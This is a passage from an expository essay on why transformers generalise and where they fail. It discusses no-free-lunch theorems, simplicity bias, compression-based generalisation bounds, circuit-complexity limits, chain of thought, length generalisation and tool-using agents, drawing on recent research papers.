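| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (first rule) | 3 |

The average is 1.5 out of 3, the same as guessing. No other set of predictions does better, because for each unseen combination four of the eight functions return 1 and four return 0. This holds whatever the five known answers were, so over all 256 functions every learner gets half of the unseen answers right on average, whether it picks the simplest rule that fits or the most complicated.

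David Wolpert proved a general version in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from a second theorem. According to the second theorem, every learner will probably do badly on some problem that another learner solves perfectly. In the small case, that problem is the function that gives the opposite of the learner's prediction for every unseen combination.

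Neither theorem shows that real problems need specialised learners. Wolpert's gives every function equal weight, and nearly all functions on a large set of inputs have no pattern. The second shows that every learner does badly on some problem, but not that anyone will come across that problem.

### Why a preference for simplicity helps

Goldblum and colleagues reply that real data is compressible and so very different from a random draw. They measure compressibility by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, given a fixed programming language. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because the program would have to contain the record. No method can compute the exact value in general, but the combined length of a compressed file and the program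 that unpacks it is an upper limit.

Compressible data is rare among all possible data. At most one string in about 500,000 has a description 20 or more bits shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. So if real datasets compress well, they can't be typical of the ones that Wolpert's theorem averages over.

To test this, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in datasets. If a network gives the right label a probability of 0.9, a suitable code needs about 0.15 bits to record it, compared with 3.3 bits for a choice among ten equally likely labels. The network also has to be stored, so its compressed size counts towards the total. The totals were still well below the size of the uncompressed labels for CIFAR-10 photographs and for most of the data tables they tried.

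A learner that favours simple functions should therefore have an advantage in many domains. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied a larger version of the Boolean example in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, and it shows most clearly how strong the preference has to be. Their functions had seven inputs, which gives 128 possible combinations. They trained fully connected networks, which have no attention or convolution, on 64 combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance.

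The networks did much better when the target function was simple, as measured by how much a standard compression method shortened the list of its 128 outputs. Giving the starting weights a wider spread weakened the networks' preference for simple functions and made their predictions of simple targets clearly worse. Networks with either spread did badly on very complex targets.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even with the weakened preference, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. That wasn't enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. There are about a million times as many functions with a complexity of 60 bits as with 40. Unless each 60-bit function is about a million times less probable than each 40-bit one, the learner will usually end up with a complex function. In the networks that generalised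 well, the preference for simple functions and the greater number of complex ones almost cancelled out.

Goldblum and colleagues looked for the same preference for simplicity in networks designed for particular kinds of data. They turned tables, including records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. These networks are built to treat neighbouring pixels as related, which is pointless for a table, yet they still made useful predictions on new rows. This result supports the argument even if methods made for tables do better, because the networks' preference for simplicity held in a format that didn't suit them.

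To test language models, the researchers generated number sequences from arithmetic formulas such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer. GPT-3 might have learned this preference for simple sequences from its training text, since people write them down more often than complicated ones. But untrained GPT-2 models, with random weights, also produced repetitive strings of two symbols far more often than irregular ones. Some of the preference therefore exists before training, although repetition is a very limited kind of simplicity.

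### Simple to describe, hard to learn

A short description doesn't guarantee that a network can learn the data. A well-encrypted book can be described almost as briefly as the original, by giving the compressed text, the encryption program and the key, but it looks random to a learner without the key.

Parity is a purer example of a simple rule that is hard to learn by gradient descent. The input is a string of bits, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. Specifying the hidden positions in a 20-bit string takes at most 20 bits, so the rule is very simple to write down. But a guess that includes all but one of the hidden positions predicts the answer no better than a coin toss. Gradient descent works by small improvements, and almost none are available here until the whole rule is in place.

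"Simple" in Goldblum and colleagues' explanation must therefore mean something narrower than "having a short program". *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several rival definitions of simplicity, such as a boundary between classes with few straight pieces, or an output that varies slowly with the input, and finds no consensus on which is right. Natural data seems to allow partial success, while parity doesn't. A model of English can lower its loss by learning which words are common, then which words follow each other, and only later how clauses fit together. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites evidence that transformers typically learn relations among a few elements before relations among many. That makes shared structure a better explanation than compressibility alone for the range of data they can learn.

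### What the compression bound guarantees

There is also a mathematical reason to expect a compressible network to do well on new data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, presents it as a bound on the gap between training error and expected error. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here h is the function the network has learned, R̂(h) is its average loss on n training examples, and R(h) is its expected loss on new examples from the same source. K is the length in bits of the shortest description of h, given the architecture.

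The proof starts with a single function chosen before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its training loss is too low by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). But training uses the data to choose the function, so the guarantee has to cover every candidate at once. One can divide the permitted failure probability δ among the candidates, giving a function with a K-bit description a share of 2^(−K) × δ. The shares add up to at most δ as long as no description is the beginning of another. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to a function's share and solving for ε gives the square root in the bound. Functions with shorter descriptions get larger shares, so their guarantees are tighter.

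Suppose that a trained network compresses to 8 million bits, or one megabyte, and that it learned from a billion independent examples. For δ = 0.05:

√[(8,000,000 × 0.693 + 3) / 2,000,000,000] ≈ 0.053

If the network is wrong on 10% of its training examples, its expected error on new ones is at most about 15%, with 95% confidence. Four times as many examples would halve the gap between the training error and this upper bound.

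The number of weights affects the bound only through the size of the compressed description. A network with 7 billion weights, stored uncompressed at 16 bits each, would give a bound of about 6.2 with the same billion examples, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. If the same network compressed to a megabyte, the guarantee would be as good as before. Such bounds can be informative in practice. Wilson cites one that limits the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

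The bound requires independent examples, but neighbouring tokens in a text depend on each other. It also requires a loss with an upper limit, which cross-entropy lacks, and a way of measuring K that is fixed before anyone sees the data. Wilson cites later versions that allow dependent tokens and unbounded losses. New examples must still come from the same source as the old ones, so a guarantee for photographs does not apply to X-rays.

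The bound applies to any function, however one arrives at it, so it explains why a compressible network with a low training loss will generalise, but not why training should find such a network for text, images and sound alike. The same guarantee covers a polynomial with a short description. Wilson uses polynomials to show that neural networks aren't alone in combining flexibility with a preference for simplicity. He fitted polynomials of up to the 15th power, with a penalty that grows with the power, so that the curve bends only as much as it must to fit the data. This did at least as well as a quadratic or an unpenalised polynomial on both simple and complex data, with few data points or many.

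So a preference for simplicity can't be all that sets neural networks apart. Wilson thinks the main difference is representation learning. A polynomial combines fixed building blocks, while a network learns its own. Two photographs of faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network trained to estimate the angle can learn to represent them with internal vectors that are close together. Learned representations matter most for images, sound and text, where distances between raw values mean little. Wilson admits it isn't entirely clear why networks learn representations so efficiently.

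### Architecture, gradient descent or scale?

Attention can't be the only source of the preference for simplicity, since fully connected and convolutional networks show the same preference. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) attributes it to particular design choices, above all the activation functions, which are the non-linear functions a network applies between its layers. The experiments on Boolean functions are consistent with this. Widening the spread of the starting weights weakened the preference in networks that used tanh as the activation function but hardly changed it in those that used ReLU.

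Architectures seem to differ in how strongly they favor simple functions. Paren trained small GPT-style transformers and fully connected networks on parity problems. The transformers coped better when some of the training labels were wrong, but did worse on parities over longer strings, where the fully connected networks kept improving with more data. A stronger preference for simple functions in transformers would explain both results. However, at the same width setting the transformer had about 35 times as many weights, and it was trained with dropout and weight decay, which discourage complicated solutions and which the other network lacked. Paren also found that on large training sets the transformer often failed to fit even the training examples within the allotted steps, so some of its failures may reflect slow training rather than a preference for the wrong function.

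*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) supports the same conclusion by comparing transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sequence one element at a time, on Boolean functions with noisy inputs. Transformers did better on parities that depend on only a few bits and on some majority votes, but they failed on Boolean functions more generally. Experiments with altered loss functions linked that failure to the transformers' preference for simple functions.

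Architectures also differ in which simple function they favour. In a 2021 study mentioned by Chemla and Nefdt, Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni trained networks on examples that fit both a linear and a hierarchical rule. Transformers and LSTMs with attention learned the hierarchical rule, while convolutional networks and LSTMs without attention learned the linear one. Attention may thus help with the nested structure of language. But it doesn't guarantee a preference for hierarchical rules, since the small transformer trained on child-directed speech mostly favoured the linear rule for yes/no questions.

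Researchers can separate the optimiser's contribution from the architecture's by removing the optimiser. They set a network's weights at random, repeatedly, until it classifies every training example correctly, and then test it on new examples. If it does as well as a trained network, the useful bias must come from the architecture. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported roughly this result. Wilson cites their study, as do Goldblum and colleagues, and both conclude that the optimiser, SGD, plays a minor role.

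Peleg and Hein (2024) challenged that conclusion in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. In their experiments, widening networks improved those trained by SGD but hardly affected the random ones, so SGD must add a bias of its own. But they could use no more than 32 training examples, because finding a random network that fits more takes too long.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) got further in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* by using a sampling method from physics to estimate how many settings of the weights give each combination of training and test accuracy, without trying every setting. To make this feasible, they restricted each weight to −1 or 1. The "random" columns below are for the smallest of their three networks and show the most common test accuracy among settings that classify every training image correctly.

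| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, SGD | Clothes, random | Clothes, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 31.7% | 56.3% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 67.3% | 75.7% |

On digits, SGD's lead shrinks from 27 points (55.9% against 28.5%) to 7 as the training set grows. On pictures of clothes, it shrinks from 25 points to 7 and then rises slightly. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's bias is essential when data is scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulates. This reconciles the earlier studies. It also undercuts the idea that SGD's bias is generally dispensable, since results are much worse without it when data is scarce.

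The randomness of SGD doesn't seem to be what helps. Ordinary gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step, had the higher average accuracy in 16 of the study's 18 comparisons. The largest of these networks had only about 152,000 weights, and none was a transformer, so the results don't show that the optimiser hardly matters for a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

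The preference for simple solutions appears to grow with scale. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple number sequences higher probabilities than smaller versions did, but they were also better language models in general and may just have learned more about such sequences from text. Wilson reports that larger networks can take up less memory than smaller ones when both are compressed after training. One suggested explanation is that as weights are added, the settings that give simple solutions multiply faster than the others, but Wilson calls the reason an open question.

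The effects of scale and the optimiser are also hard to separate. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, extra width helped only SGD-trained networks, but Pakman and colleagues found that it also helped random networks in five of six comparisons, by about one to two points. On present evidence, the architecture biases networks toward simplicity before training begins, and gradient descent adds to this bias, especially when data is scarce. The bias seems to be stronger in larger networks, but nobody has yet established why.

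### Does selection for language explain it?

None of this explains why researchers settled on the transformer rather than another network with a similar preference. Chemla and Nefdt argue that, at least for language, the choice resulted from selection, because researchers tried many models and kept those that did well on it.

Benchmarks are central to Chemla and Nefdt's case. Once researchers use a grammar test to choose between models, the test becomes a second training objective, even though nobody computes a gradient from it. A model that passes can then seem to have learned the grammar from word prediction alone, when selection also played a part. Chemla and Nefdt expect this to happen with parasitic gaps. Current models fail on them, so developers will try to fix the failure, and a later model's success will be partly due to selection. They compare the effect to publication bias in psychology,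 where journals favour positive results.

They argue that to show language needs no special bias, one would have to pick learners at random from those without a bias for language and check that these learners acquire language as people do from the same input. They know of no attempt to do this.

However, selection can hardly have built detailed knowledge of a language into the architecture, though it can favour a powerful general bias, such as the one attention provides. Picking one design from 100 million takes only 27 bits of information. Selection over many generations might raise the total to hundreds or thousands of bits, but that is still very little room for the grammar of English. Goldblum and colleagues point out that the code for a nearly state-of-the-art vision model can fit into 280 characters if it uses a standard software library. They also calculate that someone could use 20,000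 test examples to choose the best of 100 million models and, with more than 99% probability, its score on new examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its test score.

Quintin Pope (2023) compares human learning to the transformer in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Yudkowsky had argued that humans aren't fully general minds because evolution fitted them to particular tasks. Pope replies that evolution gave humans a learning process, which can be general even if it evolved for a few purposes. Similarly, researchers found the transformer while looking for good language models, and it then learned to recognise images, act in games and process audio with almost no modification. He therefore thinks it is wrong to call the architecture specialised for language.

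This is good evidence against a bias that helps only with language, and so is the fact that small transformers only mildly prefer human languages to impossible ones. Such breadth was not inevitable. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that standard transformers are rarely optimal for a given task and that variants tuned to narrow algorithmic tasks lose much of their generality.

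"Almost no modification" is an overstatement, though, because image tokenizers do a lot of the processing. Some of the successes Pope has in mind also used labelled pictures or rewards instead of next-token prediction, so they are better evidence for the generality of the architecture than for that of the architecture and next-token prediction combined. Researchers also publish successes more readily than failures, so a list of domains where transformers work will make them look more general than they are.

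Pope's examples don't undermine Chemla and Nefdt's main conclusion, because a bias that language requires can also be general enough for images. But selection on language would produce a learner that also handles images only if text and images share some structure that the selected bias fits. Pope observes that deep learning systems have improved more through larger models and more data than through changes in design, so researchers may have been selecting partly for architectures that keep improving as they grow. Such an architecture would outperform others on language, and the same property would help with any other data that is plentiful and has patterns a network can learn step by step.

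## What does it learn badly, or not at all?

The no-free-lunch theorem guarantees failures that may never matter in practice, but transformers also struggle with tasks that people care about and that a short computer program can solve. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) describes persistent weaknesses in exact arithmetic, evaluating logical formulas, and applying rules to longer or unfamiliar examples.

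A network can fail at such a task for three reasons:

- No setting of its weights computes the answer.
- A suitable setting exists, but SGD does not find it.
- SGD finds a rule that fits the training examples but gives wrong answers outside their range.

Whether more training fixes a failure depends on the cause. More training cannot help if no setting of the network's weights would do the task, but it may help if such a setting exists and has not been found yet. If the network has learned a rule that works on short inputs but fails on longer ones, any amount of further training on short inputs can leave that rule in place.

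### A fixed number of steps

Suppose the task is to give the final order of five cups in a row after a list of swaps, such as "swap the cups in places 1 and 3". A person would go down the list and update the order after each swap, so a list twice as long would take twice as many steps. A transformer that answers immediately processes all the swaps at the same time, in one pass through its layers. If it has 24 layers, it performs 24 rounds of attention, whether the list has ten swaps or ten thousand.

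A transformer could combine the swaps in pairs, turning each pair into a single rearrangement, then combine those rearrangements in pairs, and so on until one is left. Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit, so no fixed number of layers can handle every list in this way.

With only two cups, the final order depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, so a network can take a shortcut by counting all the swaps at once. Klein relied on such shortcuts when he suggested that language models compute the states of a large automaton in parallel.

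Nobody knows a shortcut for five cups, and there is good reason to think none exists. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, using circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the networks of logic gates that can solve them. The class TC⁰ contains problems, such as sorting and multiplication, that circuits can solve with a constant number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length, such as n² or n³. In the class NC¹, the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in the pairing method. David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking rearrangements of five or more objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹.

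A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, at least if its arithmetic precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such transformer can track five cups through lists of swaps of every length. Training cannot remove limits of this kind, because they hold "even with ideal parameters" (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*).

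Widening the network doesn't help much either. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot solve problems outside TC⁰ unless its width grows faster than any polynomial. Extra layers do help, and tracking the cups takes few of them. If each round of pairing took two layers, forty layers would be enough for a million swaps. So a deep network could in principle handle any list someone is likely to give it, and a failure on twenty swaps must have another cause. Other problems, such as working out everything that follows from a long list of if-then rules, seem to need many more successive steps.

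### Can a fixed network follow any instructions?

In *Transformer-Based Large Language Models Are Not General Learners*, Chen, Liang and Lin apply this kind of reasoning to prompts. They compare a language model to a universal circuit, a fixed circuit that can simulate any other circuit of similar size when given control inputs that specify which one. In a language model, the weights are fixed and the prompt serves as the control inputs.

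Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer whose size is polynomial in n cannot perform all basic operations, even on inputs much shorter than n. They also prove that if its depth is constant, it cannot faithfully execute prompts of complexity n. But the same kind of network can memorise a number of cases that is polynomial in n, so it could answer many familiar questions without being able to carry out the general procedure behind them. Chen and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why language models do so well despite the limits.

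The paper's title claims more than these theorems support. The theorems concern what a network can compute once its weights are fixed, but a learner's generality depends on what it can learn to compute from new data. A network that cannot follow every possible prompt might still learn any one of the tasks from suitable examples. Limits that depend on constant depth also matter less when a model can make many passes before it answers.

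### Writing out the steps

A language model can do more computation if it writes intermediate results before its answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Every token it writes takes another pass through all the layers, and the text serves as its memory. For the cups, it could write the new order after every swap, which requires only the previous order and the next swap. Attention can look up both.

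Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much power this adds, depending on how the number of written tokens grows with the input length n. The second row below comes from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*.

| Written tokens | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log₂ n | 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | 1,000 | Also tracking swaps, or anything else with a fixed number of possible states |
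| About n² | 1,000,000 | Also finding out whether a network of one-way streets connects two places |
| Any polynomial in n | – | Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

If the model chooses each token from two symbols, ten extra passes can produce only 1,024 different ten-token texts. A wide, shallow circuit could try them all at once, so the extra passes add nothing. An extra layer does more because it updates the vectors at every position.

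The proofs compare transformers with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce a chain of t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input. These terms are squared because each new token attends to all the earlier ones.

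In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove that raising the limit on a transformer's chain-of-thought steps from n to, for example, n^1.01 makes some new problem solvable, and that the same is true from any higher starting point. Translating between transformers and Turing machines gives only a coarse version of this result, in which a transformer can solve more problems with t⁹ steps than with t. To sharpen it, they pad the inputs with meaningless symbols, so that a computation takes fewer steps relative to the length of its input. If two nearby limits made the same problems solvable, padding would extend the equality to higher and higher limits until it contradicted the coarse result.

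Each written token adds computing time because it requires another pass through the network. Writing a million tokens to answer a thousand-token question takes a million passes, and Merrill and Sabharwal consider polynomially many passes through a large model impractical.

### Turing completeness

A system is Turing complete if it can imitate every Turing machine, and so run any computer program. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers with an unlimited chain of thought are Turing complete. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, object that most such proofs build a different transformer for each maximum input length, while in practice people use one model for everything.

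A single transformer with finite precision provably cannot do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought. Because it stores only a fixed number of decimal places, its codes for distant positions eventually repeat, and very small attention weights round to zero.

Unlimited precision would not fully solve the problem. Suppose one token changes in an input of n tokens, other than the last. Qiao and colleagues show that the output of a transformer with L layers then changes by at most

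C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends on the network but not on the input. For two layers, this limit is 500 times smaller at a million tokens than at a thousand. Yet changing one digit in a long sum changes the answer, however long the sum is. Beyond some length, the network can no longer favour the right next token over the wrong one by any fixed margin.

The positive results rest on different assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal, for instance, let precision grow with the length of the text and use an idealised form of attention that can ignore irrelevant positions completely. The disagreement has little bearing on inputs of ordinary length, and no physical computer is strictly Turing complete, because its memory is finite.

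A larger limitation is that all these theorems are about which weights exist, rather than which weights training finds. To prove that a transformer can do something, a mathematician typically chooses the weights by hand, and the proof gives no reason to think that SGD would find them. But a proof that no suitable weights exist applies to every training method.

### What gradient descent finds

A transformer can represent the parity rule described earlier in a single pass, but gradient descent gets almost no guidance towards it. Huang and colleagues cite proofs that transformers can learn parity by gradient descent if the models write out intermediate results. They prove the same for tracking rearrangements, and believe this is the first such guarantee for a problem outside TC⁰ (assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ).

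The proof covers a single-layer network whose training examples include the correct value after every step. Ordinary text often leaves such steps out, so the proof doesn't show that a network would learn the procedure by predicting web pages.

Even when gradient descent succeeds, it may be slow or work only from some starting points. Teney and colleagues measured how much this depends on the architecture. A transformer has two main kinds of non-linear function. The feed-forward layers pass each number through a fixed curve, usually GeLU, and the attention layers use softmax, the exponential formula given earlier. The researchers replaced these functions with splines, curves made of straight segments whose corners can move up or down during training.

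They first trained several networks on the same task, each with its own weights but all sharing the same splines. They adjusted the splines on examples not used to train the weights, which kept the splines from adapting to the quirks of one network. They then froze the splines and trained a new network from scratch, either on the same task or on another. If it did better than a standard transformer, the learned splines must have suited the task better.

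They used eight small algorithmic tasks:

| Task | What the network has to produce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MEMORIZE | An arbitrary number assigned to a pair of numbers | 23, 12 → 10 |
| PARENTHESES | Whether brackets balance | ( ) → balanced |
| ADDMOD | The remainder when a sum is divided by 97 | 96, 2 → 1 |
| HAYSTACK | The symbol that followed a given marker | 2 p 9 k 3 b, 9 → k |
| ADD | The sum of two four-digit numbers | 1009 + 1092 → 2101 |
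| ADDREVERSED | The same, with the digits reversed | 9001 + 2901 → 1012 |
| COPY | The input again | 9 4 8 7 → 9 4 8 7 |
| MANO | The remainder when a nested calculation is divided by 7 | (2−(6−1))×3 → 5 |

On ADD and MANO, networks with the new curves learned two to three times faster, even though the standard transformer was trained at its highest stable learning rate. On some tasks, the new curves also removed the large differences in speed and accuracy that the standard transformer showed with different random starting weights. On MANO, standard networks fitted the training examples perfectly but made mistakes on new ones, and the new curves corrected these mistakes. Most of the benefit came from the feed-forward layers. Splines in the attention layers were hard to optimise and added little.

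The improvements mostly did not transfer from one algorithmic task to another. Curves tuned for addition helped with reversed addition, but few other pairs of tasks benefited, and many did worse than a standard transformer.

On language and code, by contrast, the gains were small but did transfer. With the new feed-forward curve, a two-layer network correctly predicted 64.3% of next tokens in a collection of simple children's stories, up from 63.7%. Curves tuned on one collection of text or code worked about equally well on the others. Code benefited somewhat more than English. On web text, a 12-layer network with 162 million weights reached a loss of 3.68, compared with 3.72 for a standard one.

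Teney and colleagues conclude that standard transformers suit natural language better than code and are "clearly ill-equipped to learn algorithmic skills". The comparison is convincing, but "ill-equipped" is too strong for several of these tasks, on which the standard transformer also reached perfect accuracy, only later. The researchers call their experiments tiny relative to leading language models and accept that the differences may vanish with more data. They also did not try tuning one set of curves on several tasks at once, so a design that suits both language and algorithms may exist. The results do support the conclusion that the standard transformer is closer to the best design for text than for exact procedures, as one would expect if researchers selected it largely for its performance on text.

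### Rules that break on longer inputs

The COPY task shows the third kind of failure. Teney and colleagues trained networks to copy sequences of 2 to 10 symbols, drawn from a set of eight, and tested them on sequences of 16 to 20. The standard transformer failed completely on the longer sequences.

One likely reason is the position encoding. The standard network learns a separate vector for each position. An example with ten symbols fills 21 positions: ten for the input, one for a separator and ten for the copy. An example with twenty symbols fills 41, and training has never adjusted the vectors for the last 20 positions.

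A better position encoding would still not guarantee that a network learns a general rule. Suppose a network learned to copy a sequence by finding the last three symbols it had written in the input and writing the symbol that came next there. This rule works unless the same three-symbol string occurs twice in the input. With eight possible symbols, about 5% of random ten-symbol sequences contain such a repeat, compared with about 23% of twenty-symbol sequences. Training on short sequences would therefore do little to discourage the rule, even though it would often fail on longer ones.

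ALiBi, an existing encoding that weakens attention in proportion to distance, allowed some correct copying of slightly longer sequences. Splines tuned on sequences of up to 15 symbols did better, but they were tuned on longer examples than the weights were trained on. The researchers do not claim to have solved the problem.

Whether a network learns a rule that works on longer sequences can depend on its random starting weights. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different numbers. The networks all learned to do this perfectly, but by two different methods. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted every sequence and the others failed on nearly all of them. Only the networks that needed both layers could also sort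 much longer sequences.

The difference comes from numbers that are close together. Sixteen numbers between 1 and 128 are about eight apart on average. Longer sequences have smaller gaps, and when all 128 numbers appear, every gap is 1. The one-layer method could not reliably tell close numbers apart. It failed even on short runs of consecutive numbers, which random training sequences almost never contained.

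With ordinary settings, 26 of 100 networks with different starting weights learned the method that works at greater lengths. Increasing the spread of the second layer's starting weights from 0.010 to 0.013 made all 100 learn it. When the first layer's spread was increased to 0.012 instead, none did. An accuracy of 100% at the training length did not show which method a network had learned.

On the related task of finding the smallest number, the networks that used one attention layer did better on long sequences, so the more complex method isn't always safer. A preference for simple solutions, which explains much of the transformer's success elsewhere, therefore doesn't reliably select the rule that continues to work.

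The structure of the task also matters. Huang and colleagues compared two kinds of tracking. One resembles moving a hand around a clock face with six positions, where exactly one move leads from any position to any other. The other follows a single object through rearrangements of five objects, where 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements take it from place 2 to place 5. Because many moves have the same effect in the second task, irrelevant steps in the text draw attention away from the relevant one.

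Networks trained on short clock problems solved much longer ones almost perfectly. On rearrangement problems, they succeeded only up to a constant multiple of the training length. The researchers extended this range by having a network solve problems about twice as long as before, training it on its own written solutions, and repeating the process.

In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) studied an ideal learner that is trained on every possible sequence up to some length and knows the maximum size of the rule it must learn. They proved that no algorithm can calculate a length that is enough for learning all such rules, even for transformers with two layers. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, which mathematicians have proved no algorithm can do.

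For transformers with fixed precision, which are closer to real ones, a sufficient example length can be calculated, but it grows exponentially with the size of the rule. In the worst case, the learner needs an example that long. Many rules are much easier to learn. Fairly short sequences are enough, for example, to learn to tell whether a sequence contains more a's than b's. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't imply that transformers fail at most tasks.

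### Do scale, written reasoning and tools remove the limits?

Much of this evidence comes from small networks, often tested without tools or written steps. Developers of large language models can reply that they have workarounds for all three kinds of failure.

Scale alone is the weakest part of that reply. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that the number of weights or training examples often does not determine whether a model can handle longer inputs. In a 2021 study by Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues, models with 50 million to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. After training on 30-digit numbers, models could add 60-digit ones, so the range of the examples mattered more than the size of the network. In *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?*, Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested large pretrained language models on finding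 and copying items in a sequence, and concluded that pretraining does not remove the basic limits on length. Neither study includes the largest models of 2026, which may fail only at much greater lengths.

Having the model write out its reasoning works better. This removes the limit on successive steps for every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and it can make a task learnable that gradient descent would otherwise fail to learn. But a long chain of thought is a long input, so the problems with length return. Even a small error rate also compounds over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, will complete a thousand steps correctly only about 37% of the time.

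Tools can keep each step short. Qiao and colleagues prove that a system of finite-precision transformers is Turing complete if a program calls them repeatedly, stores their results in external memory and gives them simple tools for reading and writing it. They call such a system an agent.

They also tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. In the first condition, a language model had to answer in a single response, though it could write out its reasoning. In the second, the model chose the next operation, a program extracted it with its two numbers, the model calculated the result, and the program put the result back into the expression. The program did no arithmetic and did not correct the model's choices. With 30 operations, accuracy was higher in the second condition by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air.

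For GLM4.5-air, accuracy over all the expressions rose from 72.9% to 83.4%. Mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but incomplete or wrongly formatted answers rose from 11 to 90. On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better than the single response because every extra step was another chance to make a mistake. These models are small or mid-sized by 2026 standards, so stronger models may not show gains of the same size.

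Written reasoning and tools overcome many of these failures, but they aren't equally good evidence of learning. When a model passes a sum to a calculator, the right answer shows that it has learned when to use a calculator, not that it has learned to add. In a chain of thought, the network computes every step itself, so success shows what a transformer can do. That success is weaker evidence of what next-token prediction can teach, since reinforcement learning usually contributes too.

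## What does a capacity to learn tell us about a trained model?

Many of the results so far concern what a training recipe can learn. That a recipe can learn a task does not show that a particular model trained with it can do the task, because the model's abilities also depend on what happened in its single training run, on one collection of data.

Write R for the recipe, D for the data and C for the compute, so that training produces the network R(D, C). The two claims are then:

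- The recipe can learn X: for some D and C, the network R(D, C) can do X.
- This model can do X: the network R(D₀, C₀) can do X, where D₀ and C₀ are the data and compute that its developers used.

The claim about the model implies the claim about the recipe, because one success shows that success is possible. The reverse doesn't hold, so one model's failure doesn't show that the recipe has failed.

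### What has to go right in training

Suppose someone trains two copies of a transformer from the same random starting weights, one only on English text and the other only on photographs. Either copy could have learned to write about herons or to complete a picture of one, but after training each has only the skill that its own training gave it.

A model can develop a skill only if its training data contains that skill in some form. A model trained only on text can learn from field guides that herons have long legs, but field guides don't list the pixel values of a photograph. Data in one format can still include some content we associate with another. Photographs include shop signs, from which an image model might learn the shapes of some words, and text includes pictures made of punctuation marks.

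The training objective must also reward the skill, and it may do so only weakly. In Henighan and colleagues' fits, a network with 100 million weights has a loss of about 2.36 per token on 32×32 photographs, or about 10,400 bits per image. Knowing which of 1,000 categories the main object belongs to can save at most 10 of those bits on average, or about 0.1%. A different problem with the text model is that its loss rewards the likely continuation whether or not it is true. If 70% of the documents on some topic repeat the same mistake, the model minimizes its loss by giving that mistake a probability of 0.7.

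Even with the right data and objective, gradient descent still has to find suitable weights. Of the 100 small sorting networks described earlier, only 26 learned the method that works on longer lists, although all had the same architecture and task. A learned skill must also work on new cases. A text model that adds 15-digit numbers may fail on 20-digit ones, and an image model trained on holiday photographs may be no use for X-rays.

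Whether a model can do something is also not always obvious. A linear probe can separate many kinds of object using iGPT's internal vectors, so in one sense the model can tell a heron from a flamingo. But it outputs only pixels, so it cannot name either bird on its own. A network may therefore have a skill that its users cannot access.

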